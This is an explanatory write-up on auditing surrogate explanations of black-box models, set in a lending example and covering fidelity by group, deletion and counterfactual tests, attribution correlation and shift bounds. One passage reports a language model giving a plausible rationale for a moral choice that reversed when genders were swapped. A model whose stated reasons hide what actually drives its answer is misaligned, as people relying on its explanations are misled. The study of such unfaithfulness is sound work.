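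Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, model how the scores of several classifiers are distributed within each true class, infer a probable label for every unlabelled input, and evaluate the classifiers against those labels. With 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, their estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled examples alone. The lender would have to replace the true labels used in their tests with f's decisions, and supply several surrogates that produce scores. If those surrogates all approved the same young businesses that f refuses, the method could wrongly infer that f approves them too. Prediction-powered inference is safer here because it uses f's actual decisions to correct such errors.

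Stand-in labels can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. For a margin of two points, the lender would need about 500 queries with the stand-in labels that are wrong 5% of the time, compared with 865 without them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning sample sizes this way.

### Fidelity by group

A random sample of 400 applications contains about 320 from salaried applicants and 80 from self-employed ones. If the tree's fidelity is 95% for the first group and 70% for the second, as in the earlier example, the lender learns much less about the group with the worse explanations. It can do better by drawing 200 at random from each group:

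| Audit sample | Overall | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 from the whole pool | 90% ± 2.9 | 95% ± 2.4 | 70% ± 10.0 |
| 200 from each group | 90% ± 2.7 | 95% ± 3.0 | 70% ± 6.4 |

The equal split also improves the overall estimate, because it uses more queries where agreement is least predictable. The lender must weight the two results by group size. Without weighting, the average of the 400 answers would be 82.5%.

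Stand-in labels are least useful for the self-employed. Suppose g matches 95% of the labels on salaried applicants and 80% on the self-employed, which averages to the reported 92%. As before, about 1% of the salaried labels and 21% of the self-employed labels are wrong. Agreement with the labels then overstates fidelity for the self-employed by ten points, and the limits a − e and a + e place that fidelity between 59% and 100%. With the sample of 400 from the whole pool, untuned prediction-powered inference cuts the margin from 2.4 points to 1.1 for salaried applicants, but only from 10.0 to 9.9 for the self-employed.

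#### Measured gaps

Differences of this kind occur in real data. Balagopalan and colleagues trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets and explained them with two local methods (LIME and SHAP) and two global surrogates, a shallow decision tree and an additive model. They measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average, and the mean difference between groups. These are their results, in percentage points, for the global surrogates of the neural networks:

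| Prediction task | Groups | Tree, worst group below average | Tree, between groups | Additive model, worst group below average | Additive model, between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 11.5 | 7.4 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

LIME had larger gaps on two of the datasets. Its fidelity to the neural networks differed by 20.6 points between men and women on the income data, and on the bar-exam data it was 21.4 points below average for the racial group with the lowest fidelity. All of these explanations had an overall fidelity above 85%, so the gaps were not visible in the average. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, so an auditor who checks only minorities can miss it.

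Training on equal numbers from each group did not reliably narrow the gaps for trees. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) suggest why in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They trained black boxes on simulated data, changing one property of the data at a time, and explained them with LIME. The fidelity gap between groups was at most 1.6 points when they made one group scarce, but up to 27.6 points when the relationship between a predictor and the outcome differed strongly between groups. A flexible black box learns a separate pattern for each group, and a simple explanation may not capture both. If this causes the lender's gap, extra queries about self-employed applicants will help less than a larger tree or a separate tree for each group.

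These simulations changed the black box's training data, not a global surrogate's, so they don't show that scarce data doesn't harm a surrogate tree. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a study of healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP had lower fidelity for minority patients. The study attributed this to the small number of such patients in the training data.

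The type of black box also matters. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments with LIME, the gaps in accuracy were larger for the neural network than for the logistic regression on all four datasets. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) compares surrogates of 32 clinical models that a language model and an analyst each built by querying the models. The language model's surrogates were closer to the originals than the analyst's in most cases. They were least faithful for neural networks, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be hardest to describe.

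#### What a group gap can hide

Auditing each group can reveal discrimination that reading the surrogate tree misses. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* considers a black box that refuses every member of a subgroup, even though they are otherwise the same as everyone else. The operator of the black box can push the surrogate's test for group membership as far down the tree as it wants, so a tree limited to depth four may leave the test out. An auditor who measured fidelity for the subgroup would still see that the tree and the black box disagree.

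A surrogate can also make f look fairer than it is. Suppose f refuses 50% of self-employed applicants and 25% of salaried ones, while the surrogate g refuses 30% and 25%. The difference in refusal rates is 25 points for f but only five for g. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two differences, 20 points here, always equals the difference between the groups in the surrogate's average signed error, in which wrong approvals and wrong refusals offset each other. An audit should therefore report the direction of the disagreements in each group as well as their number.

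### When one answer is rare

High agreement is easy to achieve when f nearly always gives the same answer. If f refuses 3% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone has 97% fidelity and explains no refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement expected when g and f give their answers independently at their usual rates, then

kappa = (p − q) / (1 − q)

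For the tree that approves everyone, p and q are both 97%, so kappa is zero. In the example with the two refusal rates, q is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% for salaried applicants, which gives a kappa of 0.87. For the self-employed, q is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.40.

When Balagopalan and colleagues removed every bar-exam feature that carried information about race, all of their models predicted the same outcome for everyone. The fidelity gaps were therefore zero, but the explanations were trivial. On the intensive-care data, a similar restriction left black boxes that predicted death for only about 3% of patients. The gaps between men and women in how often the surrogate agreed with the black box fell to 0.6 points or less. But the gap for trees was still as large as 6.6 points in AUROC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a patient whom the black box predicts will die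 above one whom it predicts will survive.

Kappa summarizes agreement across both decisions, but an applicant who receives a refusal letter cares about how often g reproduces f's refusals. Among every 100 self-employed applicants in the example, f refuses 50, g refuses 30, and they disagree on 30, which means g approves 25 of the people f refuses and refuses five whom f approves. The tree reproduces only half of f's refusals in this group, even though its fidelity there is 70%. For the other half, its path leads to "approve", so it gives the lender no reason to put in the letter.

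This rate needs its own margin of error, because only the refusals in the audit sample count towards it. Of 200 self-employed applicants, about 100 would be refused, giving a margin of about ten points. If f refused only 2% of applicants, a random audit of 400 would contain about eight refusals. The lender could find more by sampling heavily from applications that an old copy of f refuses. It would also need to sample the rest and weight each answer by how many applications it represents.

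## Testing whether the surrogate gives the black box's reasons

A surrogate g can pass an audit of its outputs while using different features from the black box f. In the earlier example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, f tests whether x2 is at least zero and g tests x1 instead, but g matches f on every input because the two features always coincide.

Real features rarely coincide perfectly, but a partial overlap is enough to mislead an auditor. In this example, g and f agree when x1 and x2 fall on the same side of zero and disagree otherwise. If x1 and x2 fall on the same side for 95% of inputs, g's fidelity is 95%, which is higher than the lender's tree achieves, yet g's reason is still wrong for every input. To test reasons, an analyst has to compare the models' rules or check how f's output changes when the inputs change.

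### Black boxes with known rules

The most direct test treats a readable model as a black box, giving the explanation method access only to the model's outputs, and then compares the resulting explanation with the model's actual rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues did this with records of defendants released on bail in two US states. They trained the readable model on data from one state and built the explanations from data from the other.

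When f was a logistic regression, they measured the distance between its weights and those of g:

coefficient mismatch = √ Σ (weight of feature j in g − weight of feature j in f)²

The mismatch was 4.37 for LIME, 4.28 for SHAP and 2.69 for ROPE, their own method for building surrogates that withstand a shift. When f was a set of if-then rules, they counted the rules and features it shared with each surrogate. ROPE shared 6.2 rules and 15.9 features with f, compared with 4.4 and 11.8 for MUSE, an earlier rule-based method.

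These counts favour longer explanations, since every extra feature is another chance of a match. Comparing rules can also make an explanation look worse than it is, because two trees with different tests at the root can make the same decisions. For example, a tree that tests debt and then time in the job can be equivalent to one that tests them in the opposite order.

The lender could run this kind of test without querying the vendor. It could write its own loan rule, label its pool with that rule, fit a depth-four tree to 1,000 of the labels and check whether the tree recovers the features the rule uses. If it doesn't, the lender has little reason to trust the same procedure with f. Success would be weaker evidence, because the vendor's model is probably more complicated than any rule the lender would write.

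### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose f refuses anyone with under two years in the job, while g refuses anyone whose debts exceed half of their income. Applicant A has debts of 60% of her income and one year in her job. Applicant B has debts of 40% and five years in his. The lender changes one fact at a time and compares the two models' decisions:

| Application | Decision by f | Decision by g |
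|---|---|---|
| A, as submitted | Refuse | Refuse |
| A, with three years in the job | Approve | Refuse |
| A, with debts of 40% | Refuse | Approve |
| B, as submitted | Approve | Approve |
| B, with one year in the job | Refuse | Approve |
| B, with debts of 60% | Approve | Refuse |

The models agree on both original applications and disagree on all four altered ones. Six queries to f are enough to show that g gives the wrong reason for both applicants.

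To score this test, write x′ for the input x with one feature changed, and count "refuse" as 1 and "approve" as 0:

response gap = | [g(x′) − g(x)] − [f(x′) − f(x)] |

The gap is zero if both models respond to the change in the same way. It is 1 for each of the four changes in the table.

Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a link between this gap and fidelity. Their bound uses the surrogate's largest error at each input under any permitted small change. If these largest errors average at most ε, the response gap for any one permitted change averages at most 2ε. This holds because the gap at an input x can't exceed the mismatch between g and f at x plus their mismatch at the altered input x′. High fidelity therefore guarantees the right responses to such changes, but only if it extends to the altered inputs. The lender's audit didn't check this, because it covered only applications as people submitted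 them.

Changing one feature at a time can miss reasons that overlap. Suppose f refuses anyone who has either high debts or a short time in the job, and applicant A has both. Changing only one will not get A approved, so neither appears to matter. Changing both at once would show that they do, but testing every combination of changes on a path with four conditions would take 15 queries. A change can also be too small to have an effect. If the cut-off is two years, moving A from 12 months in the job to 18 would not alter the decision.

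### Deleting features

Many tests delete features instead of changing them to a chosen value. With images this may mean blacking out pixels, and with a loan form it may mean replacing an answer with a typical one. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two standard scores. Let E be the set of features that an explanation picks out, and let conf be f's confidence in its original decision:

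sufficiency = conf(x) − conf(x with only E kept)

comprehensiveness = conf(x) − conf(x with E deleted)

A good explanation has low sufficiency, because f's confidence score stays about the same when f is given only the features the explanation identifies. It also has high comprehensiveness, because the score drops when those features are removed. The lender's vendor doesn't report confidence scores, so the lender would have to use 1 as the score if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes.

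An explanation can do perfectly on one score and fail the other. Suppose the lender tells applicant A that f refused her because of her debts, and deletes a fact by replacing it with the value for a typical approved applicant. The result depends on how f combines debts with time in the job:

| Rule that f follows | Only debts kept | Only debts deleted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
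| Refuse if either is bad | Refuse | Refuse | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| Refuse only if both are bad | Approve | Approve | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

Under the "either" rule, A's debts are enough for a refusal, but f would refuse her without them too. Under the "both" rule, f would approve her without the debts, but they aren't enough for a refusal. Before it chooses a score, the lender should decide whether to tell applicants that the reason given was enough for a refusal or that they would have been approved without it.

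Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, describe a related score based on correct predictions:

Fid⁺ = share of inputs f gets right − share it gets right after E is deleted

A companion score, Fid⁻, measures the accuracy lost when everything except E is deleted. Both scores use the true label, which is unsuitable for testing a surrogate. If f refused an applicant because of debts, but the applicant would have repaid, deleting the debts would correct f's decision and lower Fid⁺, even though the explanation had found the cause. Counting changed decisions instead of lost accuracy avoids this problem.

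### Inputs the black box never saw

Deletion can produce inputs unlike any in f's training data. If the vendor's software reads a blank income as zero, deleting a salaried applicant's income creates an employee who earns nothing, and f's rejection of this impossible applicant is poor evidence of how it treats real incomes. Zheng and colleagues found that completely random explanations sometimes scored higher on plain deletion tests than explanations that matched the known correct one.

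Hase and colleagues give an example in which the altered input is never realistic: a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To delete the word, the analyst replaces it with a special mask symbol that never appeared in training, so the altered input is the same for every word. The model's output for the mask depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, so every score calculated from that output depends on them too.

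They also reject a common way of stating the problem, that nobody can tell whether the deletion or the strangeness of the new input changed the output. They argue that the cause is clear for a particular trained model, since the analyst replaced the features and the output changed. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and a score based on strange inputs partly reflects accidents of training. In lending, f's response to the employee without an income is a fact about f, but it has no bearing on any real applicant's refusal.

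#### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain) tests explanation methods by deleting features and training a new model on the altered data, so that deletions are normal for that model. For each explanation method, the analyst deletes the features it ranks as most important from every input, trains the new model on what remains and measures how much accuracy falls. A large fall is meant to show that the method found important features.

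Retraining is a seriously flawed test of f because the new model can use different features from f. In the example with coinciding features, f uses only x2. If the analyst deletes x2 and retrains, the new model can use x1 instead and lose no accuracy, so x2 appears unimportant. ROAR measures whether the remaining features can replace the deleted ones, so it can't show which features f depends on.

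Zheng and colleagues describe another problem, information leakage. If an explanation method tends to delete the centre of cat pictures and the edge of dog pictures, the new model can identify the animal from the position of the hole. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that *ROAD*, a later method, fills in the deleted pixels instead of retraining.

#### Training on incomplete inputs

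Hase and colleagues instead change how f is trained. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but most of its words deleted at random. This method, which they call counterfactual training, lowered test accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with deleted words by up to 22.9 points.

It also changed the explanation scores greatly. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, explanations chosen by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 for the ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency worsened from −1.5 for the ordinary models to 15.4 for the retrained ones. The negative figure means that the ordinary models were slightly more confident with at least half of the text removed. Hase and colleagues conclude that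 high scores are easier to reach when the inputs are strange, because more sets of words then push the model's confidence to an extreme. They warn against preferring an ordinary model because it seems easier to explain.

Zheng and colleagues' method, F-Fidelity, needs less training. The analyst fine-tunes a copy of f on inputs with random parts deleted, up to a fixed share of the input. The test then deletes a random part of the explanation, never more than that share of the input, so the deletions resemble those in the fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning deletions are random, the copy can't learn to recognise a particular explanation method.

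To check the scores themselves, Zheng and colleagues took explanations that they assumed to be good and replaced growing shares of them with noise. Deleting the "important" pixels should do less damage as the noise increases, so the correlation between noise and damage should be −1. These are the results for image classifiers, with explanations from two methods, SmoothGrad Squared and GradCAM:

| Images and explanation | Plain deletion | ROAR | Partial deletion only | F-Fidelity |
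|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, plain deletion and ROAR ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. F-Fidelity was right or nearly right in every row, though it still misplaced some explanations where it scored −0.60. The scores were much more reliable when the test deleted the unimportant pixels and kept the important ones, and all four methods then ranked the explanations correctly in these image tests.

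Both repairs require access to f's weights or training, which the lender doesn't have. F-Fidelity also tests a fine-tuned copy instead of the deployed model. Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier method that uses a separate evaluation model, because its scores may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model being explained.

#### A requirement on the interventions

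Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn the point about strange inputs into part of their definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful, for a given set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The change in output that the attribution predicts is within ξ of the change that actually occurs.
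- **Validity.** The model's training included the kind of altered input that the intervention creates, or explicitly prepared the model for it.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trains language models to meet such conditions. They argue that explanations added after ordinary training can't guarantee these conditions. Their own model learns by filling in masked words, so masking a word during a test gives it input like its training data.

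Taken strictly, the validity condition rules out deletion tests for most models whose makers didn't plan for such tests. Tests that swap one realistic value for another meet it more easily. The vendor's training data very probably included people with one year in the job and people with three, so changing applicant A's answer from one to the other should give f a fairly ordinary input. Blanking the answer would be valid only if the vendor had trained f on incomplete forms. The lender can't confirm what the training data included without asking the vendor.

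### Scores that disagree

Even on reasonable inputs, a high score on one test is weak evidence of a high score on another. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three tests (sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity) can disagree. In their proof, infidelity depends on the size of every attribution, whereas sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on which two features rank highest.

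For example, suppose that deleting four features one at a time lowers f's output by 4, 3, 2.9 and 0, and that the effects are additive. One explanation gives attributions of 8, 6, 5.8 and 0, and a second gives 4, 2.9, 3 and 0. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between the attributions and the true drops, which is about 8.4 for the first explanation and 0.005 for the second. But the first does better on sufficiency and comprehensiveness because it identifies the top two features correctly. That is what an applicant needs from a letter giving two reasons, whereas an analyst who wants to know how much each feature counts needs accurate sizes.

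Correlations between faithfulness scores are mixed. *DocXEval* (2026) compared explanation methods for models that read documents. Five faithfulness scores, including sufficiency, ranked the methods similarly, but two others, infidelity and monotonicity, didn't correlate with any of the other scores. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a predictor and tests it on new data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, this test's rankings of four explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with one established faithfulness score and 0.43 with infidelity.

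That approach has an advantage for surrogates because it also measures how well the best possible additive explanation could match the model. No additive explanation can exactly represent a rule such as "refuse only if both are bad", so a low score can mean either that the explanation is poor or that the model combines features in a way no additive explanation could capture. Other faithfulness scores don't separate these cases.

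Small choices within a test can also change its result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the baseline, the value that replaces deleted pixels. Some tests are also too easy. One checks whether a model's attributions add up to the difference between its output for x and its output for a baseline input, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods that guarantee this sum by design pass trivially.

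An explanation method that does well on one problem may not do well on the next. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that predict about equally well. On California house prices, its rank-based faithfulness score averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, where random attributions would score about zero. On wine quality, the averages were 0.29 and 0.31.

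All of these scores depend on f's outputs, so they can't show how f computed those outputs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that deletion scores don't verify that a model processes an altered image the same way internally as the original. It also reports that image classifiers can be made highly confident about black inputs with no content. These scores are probably still adequate for a lender that needs to tell applicants which facts f used, but not for an engineer trying to repair f's internal workings.

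### Correlating attributions

An analyst can also compare a surrogate with its black box feature by feature, by calculating every feature's attribution in both models for each test input and then correlating the two lists. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, observed that researchers had largely ignored such differences in attribution. In their field, which builds readable image classifiers from existing networks, researchers usually checked whether the readable model was as accurate as the original.

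For the two loan applicants, let a fact's attribution be 1 if changing it turns a refusal into an approval, −1 if it does the opposite and 0 if the decision stays the same. The attributions for A's job, A's debts, B's job and B's debts, in that order, are 1, 0, −1, 0 for f and 0, 1, 0, −1 for g. Their correlation is zero, although f and g made the same decision as each other on each original application.

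In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on a large scale, with eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Some of these models are open, so anyone can download and inspect their weights. The others are closed, available only through their makers' interfaces. Researchers often study open models in the hope that the findings also apply to closed ones, and Chlenski and colleagues measured when they do.

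For a yes-or-no question, they recorded each model's log-odds, ℓ, which is its log-probability for "yes" minus that for "no". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change, Δℓ, as that sentence's attribution. For a surrogate S and a target T, they calculated

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ of S, ℓ of T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ of S, Δℓ of T)

Here r² is the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear fit to the other model's values explains. On 3,270 BoolQ questions, the median r² over all pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When single words were deleted instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Across seven test settings, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons between models. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which parts of the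 text mattered.

#### Why the gap can reverse

Much of this prediction fidelity comes from the models giving the same answers. Suppose two models have log-odds of 2 for every "yes" question and −2 for every "no" question, plus unrelated random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the two kinds of question are equally common, r² is 0.64. But among the "yes" questions alone, r² is zero, because only the unrelated noise varies. Attributions are less affected, because each is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the shared answer cancels out.

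Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions with the same true answer, and then only on those that both models answered correctly. These are the medians with sentences deleted:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| One true answer, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
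| The other true answer, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models answer correctly, the gap reverses, and they agree more on attributions than on confidence. The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* omits this reversal and describes prediction fidelity as substantially overstating agreement on attributions. The reversal doesn't show that correct models reach their answers for the same reasons, since even the higher r² values leave over 40% of the variation unexplained. Selecting questions that both models get right also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r² for predictions. Chlenski and colleagues present this comparison only as a diagnostic to report alongside the pooled results.

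In a loan audit, easy cases can inflate the surrogate's fidelity in the same way, which is another reason to compare it with the fidelity of a tree fitted to repayment records.

#### What the open models can and can't show

Agreement between the models' inner workings poorly predicted agreement between their attributions. A language model's attention weights determine how much it draws on each part of the text. Among the open models, average attention patterns matched with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions, with a median r² of 0.002.

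Averages also hide large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to find which sentence in a passage most influenced the closed model GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% for picking the sentence by word overlap. On the remaining questions, it did so 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the questions where its most influential sentence matched GPT-4o's.

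These surrogates are open but not readable, since each has hundreds of millions to tens of billions of parameters. Nobody trained them to imitate the model they were meant to explain, either. The figures therefore can't be applied to a small tree fitted to f's decisions. The tree might have a larger gap, because it is trained only to match outputs, or a smaller one, because it learns from f directly.

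One weakness of this measure is that r² would still be 1 if g's attributions were always half as large as f's, or always had the opposite sign. Another is that deleting sentences can create unusual inputs, as Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge. The test also needs scores, but the lender's vendor returns only decisions, so most of f's attributions would be zero and the rest would be 1 or −1.

### Predicting the black box on nearby inputs

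If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what f will do with a similar input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a test:

1. Give the model an input, such as a patient's details, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Choose a similar input, called a counterfactual.
3. Have a separate predictor guess the model's answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
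4. Ask the model about the counterfactual and see which guesses were right.

They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6/20 = 30%. A gain of 100% means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative gain means it makes predictions less accurate.

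Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 language models that explained their own answers, with five other models as predictors. They used 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

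In one such case, researchers asked GPT-5.2 to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Nothing in the original answer showed that its reasonable-sounding explanation was wrong.

In the same study, explanations written by a different model were less helpful than a model's own, even when the other model was stronger and had given the same answer. Matching a model's output was therefore not enough to explain it well. However, a surrogate tree has an advantage over those outside models because it has learned from many of f's decisions.

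#### The choice of counterfactuals

The result depends heavily on which counterfactuals the analyst picks. Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that vary only one concept at a time, because these can't show whether an explanation captures how features interact. Random edits can produce incoherent inputs, such as patients with medically inconsistent details. If the counterfactual differs too much from the original, predicting the answer requires knowledge that the explanation wasn't meant to contain. Mayne and colleagues chose real records from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features.

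This approach suits the lender because it needs no new queries. f has already decided all 400 audited applications, which form 79,800 pairs. The lender could group numerical feature values into bands, find the pairs that differ in at most two features, and have a member of staff predict f's decision on one application from its decision on the other, with and without seeing the tree's path. If few pairs are that similar, the lender could allow three differences.

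Using real pairs protects the test from strange behaviour by f on unrealistic inputs, but it can also let a wrong explanation pass. If x1 and x2 always coincide in the data, they also coincide in every real counterfactual. The surrogate that uses x1 would then predict f perfectly, and its wrong explanation would earn the highest possible gain.

When the coincidence is only partial, the lender can look for real applicants who are exceptions to it. Suppose a tree based on debts and one based on time in the job disagree on 5% of the pool. For each of those applicants, f's decision must match one tree or the other. A random audit of 400 would include about 20 of them, so the lender can get the same evidence from 20 queries by querying only such applicants. If f matches the job tree on 18 of the 20, the debt tree is a poor account of f's reasons. If f matches each tree equally often, neither is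 clearly better, and f may be using something else.

When the two reasons coincide perfectly among real applicants, only made-up applicants can separate them. The choice between the trees still matters, even though both make the same decision about everyone who applies. Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant that her debts were the reason, and she pays them off and applies again. If f uses only her time in the job, and she still has less than two years, the lender will refuse her again.

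## How far fidelity falls when the inputs change

The lender built and audited its tree g on one pool of applications but will use it to explain decisions about later ones. Fidelity is an average over a particular set of inputs, so it can fall even if neither g nor the black box f changes. (A later section covers what to do when the vendor replaces f.) The lender can use its old audit to predict fidelity on a new mix of familiar kinds of applicants, but not on applicants unlike any in the old pool.

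### A new mix of familiar applicants

Suppose that after a recession half of the applicants are self-employed, up from a fifth, but that the applicants within each group are like those who applied before. The tree still matches f on 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of the self-employed, so its overall fidelity falls from 90% to

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

Fidelity falls only because more of the applicants are now of the kind that the tree explains badly. Each applicant still gets an explanation no worse than the same person would have got a year earlier.

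The lender can predict this figure by reweighting its old audit. Write p(x) for how common an application is among the source inputs and q(x) for how common it is among the target inputs. Each audited application then gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a salaried applicant and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a self-employed one. A random audit of 400 contains about 320 salaried applicants, of whom g matches f on 304, and 80 self-employed ones, of whom it matches f on 56. The weighted estimate is (304 × 0.625 + 56 × 2.5)/400 = 82.5%, and it needs no new queries.

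The estimate has a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the original estimate, because 80 answers now determine half of the result. If the lender had audited 200 applicants from each group, the margin would be 3.5 points.

If several features have changed at once, the lender can train a classifier on equal numbers of old and new applications to tell them apart. If the classifier correctly estimates the probability s(x) that application x is new, the weight for x is s(x)/(1 − s(x)). Computing these weights also requires no outputs from f.

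The weights have to reflect every change that affects agreement between the tree and f. Suppose a quarter of the old self-employed applicants had young businesses, and the tree matches f on 40% of those applicants and 80% of the other self-employed ones, for an average of 70%. If young businesses make up half of the self-employed after the recession, fidelity for that group falls to 60% and overall fidelity is 77.5%. A lender that weighted only by employment would still predict 82.5%. Weighting by the age of the business as well would correct the prediction, but the estimate for a quarter of the new pool would then come from only about 20 applicants in the old audit.

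### Applicants of a new kind

Suppose the lender also starts accepting applications from students, who make up 10% of the new pool and were absent from the old one. For a student, p(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined. If the tree matches f on 82.5% of the other applicants, overall fidelity is between about 74% (0.9 × 82.5%), if the tree matches f on no students, and 84%, if it matches f on all of them. The old audit can't narrow this range because it included no students.

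The tree will still produce an explanation for every student, because each one falls into some leaf. But the lender fitted that leaf to other people's applications, and f may treat students in a way that those applications did not reveal. The lender can find out only by querying f about students. With a hundred queries about randomly chosen students, it could estimate fidelity for them to within ten points, which would add at most one point of error to the overall figure.

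Rare and unfamiliar applicants are hard to separate in practice. If a kind of applicant made up 0.1% of the old pool, a random audit of 400 has about a one-in-three chance of including any. If that kind grows to 10% of the new pool, each one in the audit gets a weight of 100, and a single output of f moves the estimate by 25 percentage points. Very large weights are therefore a sign that the old audit has almost no evidence about some of the new applicants.

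### What the guarantees promise

A lender that knows only how much the inputs have changed can still put a lower limit on fidelity. The total-variation distance between the source and target inputs is half the sum of the absolute differences in how common each input is:

TV = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

For the change in mix from 80/20 to 50/50, this is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. It is the share of the pool that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. At worst, g matches f on all of the inputs that disappear and on none of those that replace them, so

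target fidelity ≥ source fidelity − TV = 90% − 30% = 60%

The change replaces salaried applicants, who make up 30% of the pool, with self-employed ones. Fidelity is 95% for the salaried applicants and 70% for the self-employed ones, so overall fidelity falls by 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 points. The bound allows for a fall of 0.30 × 100 = 30 points.

Knowing more about the shift tightens the limit. If the lender knew that only the mix of the two groups had changed, but didn't know the fidelity for either group, it could rule out fidelity below 75%. In the worst case, the original 90% came from perfect agreement on salaried applicants and 50% agreement on the self-employed.

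The total-variation bound also covers unfamiliar inputs, but the distance is hard to measure when an application has many features. Two samples that record exact incomes and debts may have no applications in common. A direct comparison would then give a distance of 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

#### The Ben-David bound

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, credit Ben-David and colleagues with one of the first bounds for domain adaptation, the problem of making a model work on inputs from a new distribution. The standard form of this bound counts only the changes that models in the chosen family can detect. Write d_S and d_T for rates of disagreement on the source and target inputs. With f as the labelling rule, the bound is

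d_T(g, f) ≤ d_S(g, f) + Δ + λ

Its terms are:

- **d_S(g, f)**, the tree's infidelity on the source inputs, which is 10%.
- **Δ**, the largest difference between source and target in how often any two trees of the permitted size disagree with each other. In the literature this is half of the "HΔH-divergence".
- **λ**, the smallest value of d_S(h, f) + d_T(h, f) that a single tree h of that size can achieve.

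The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. On the target inputs, g's disagreement with f is at most its disagreement with h plus h's disagreement with f. Moving to the source inputs changes the disagreement between g and h by at most Δ. On the source inputs, g's disagreement with h is at most its disagreement with f plus h's disagreement with f. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

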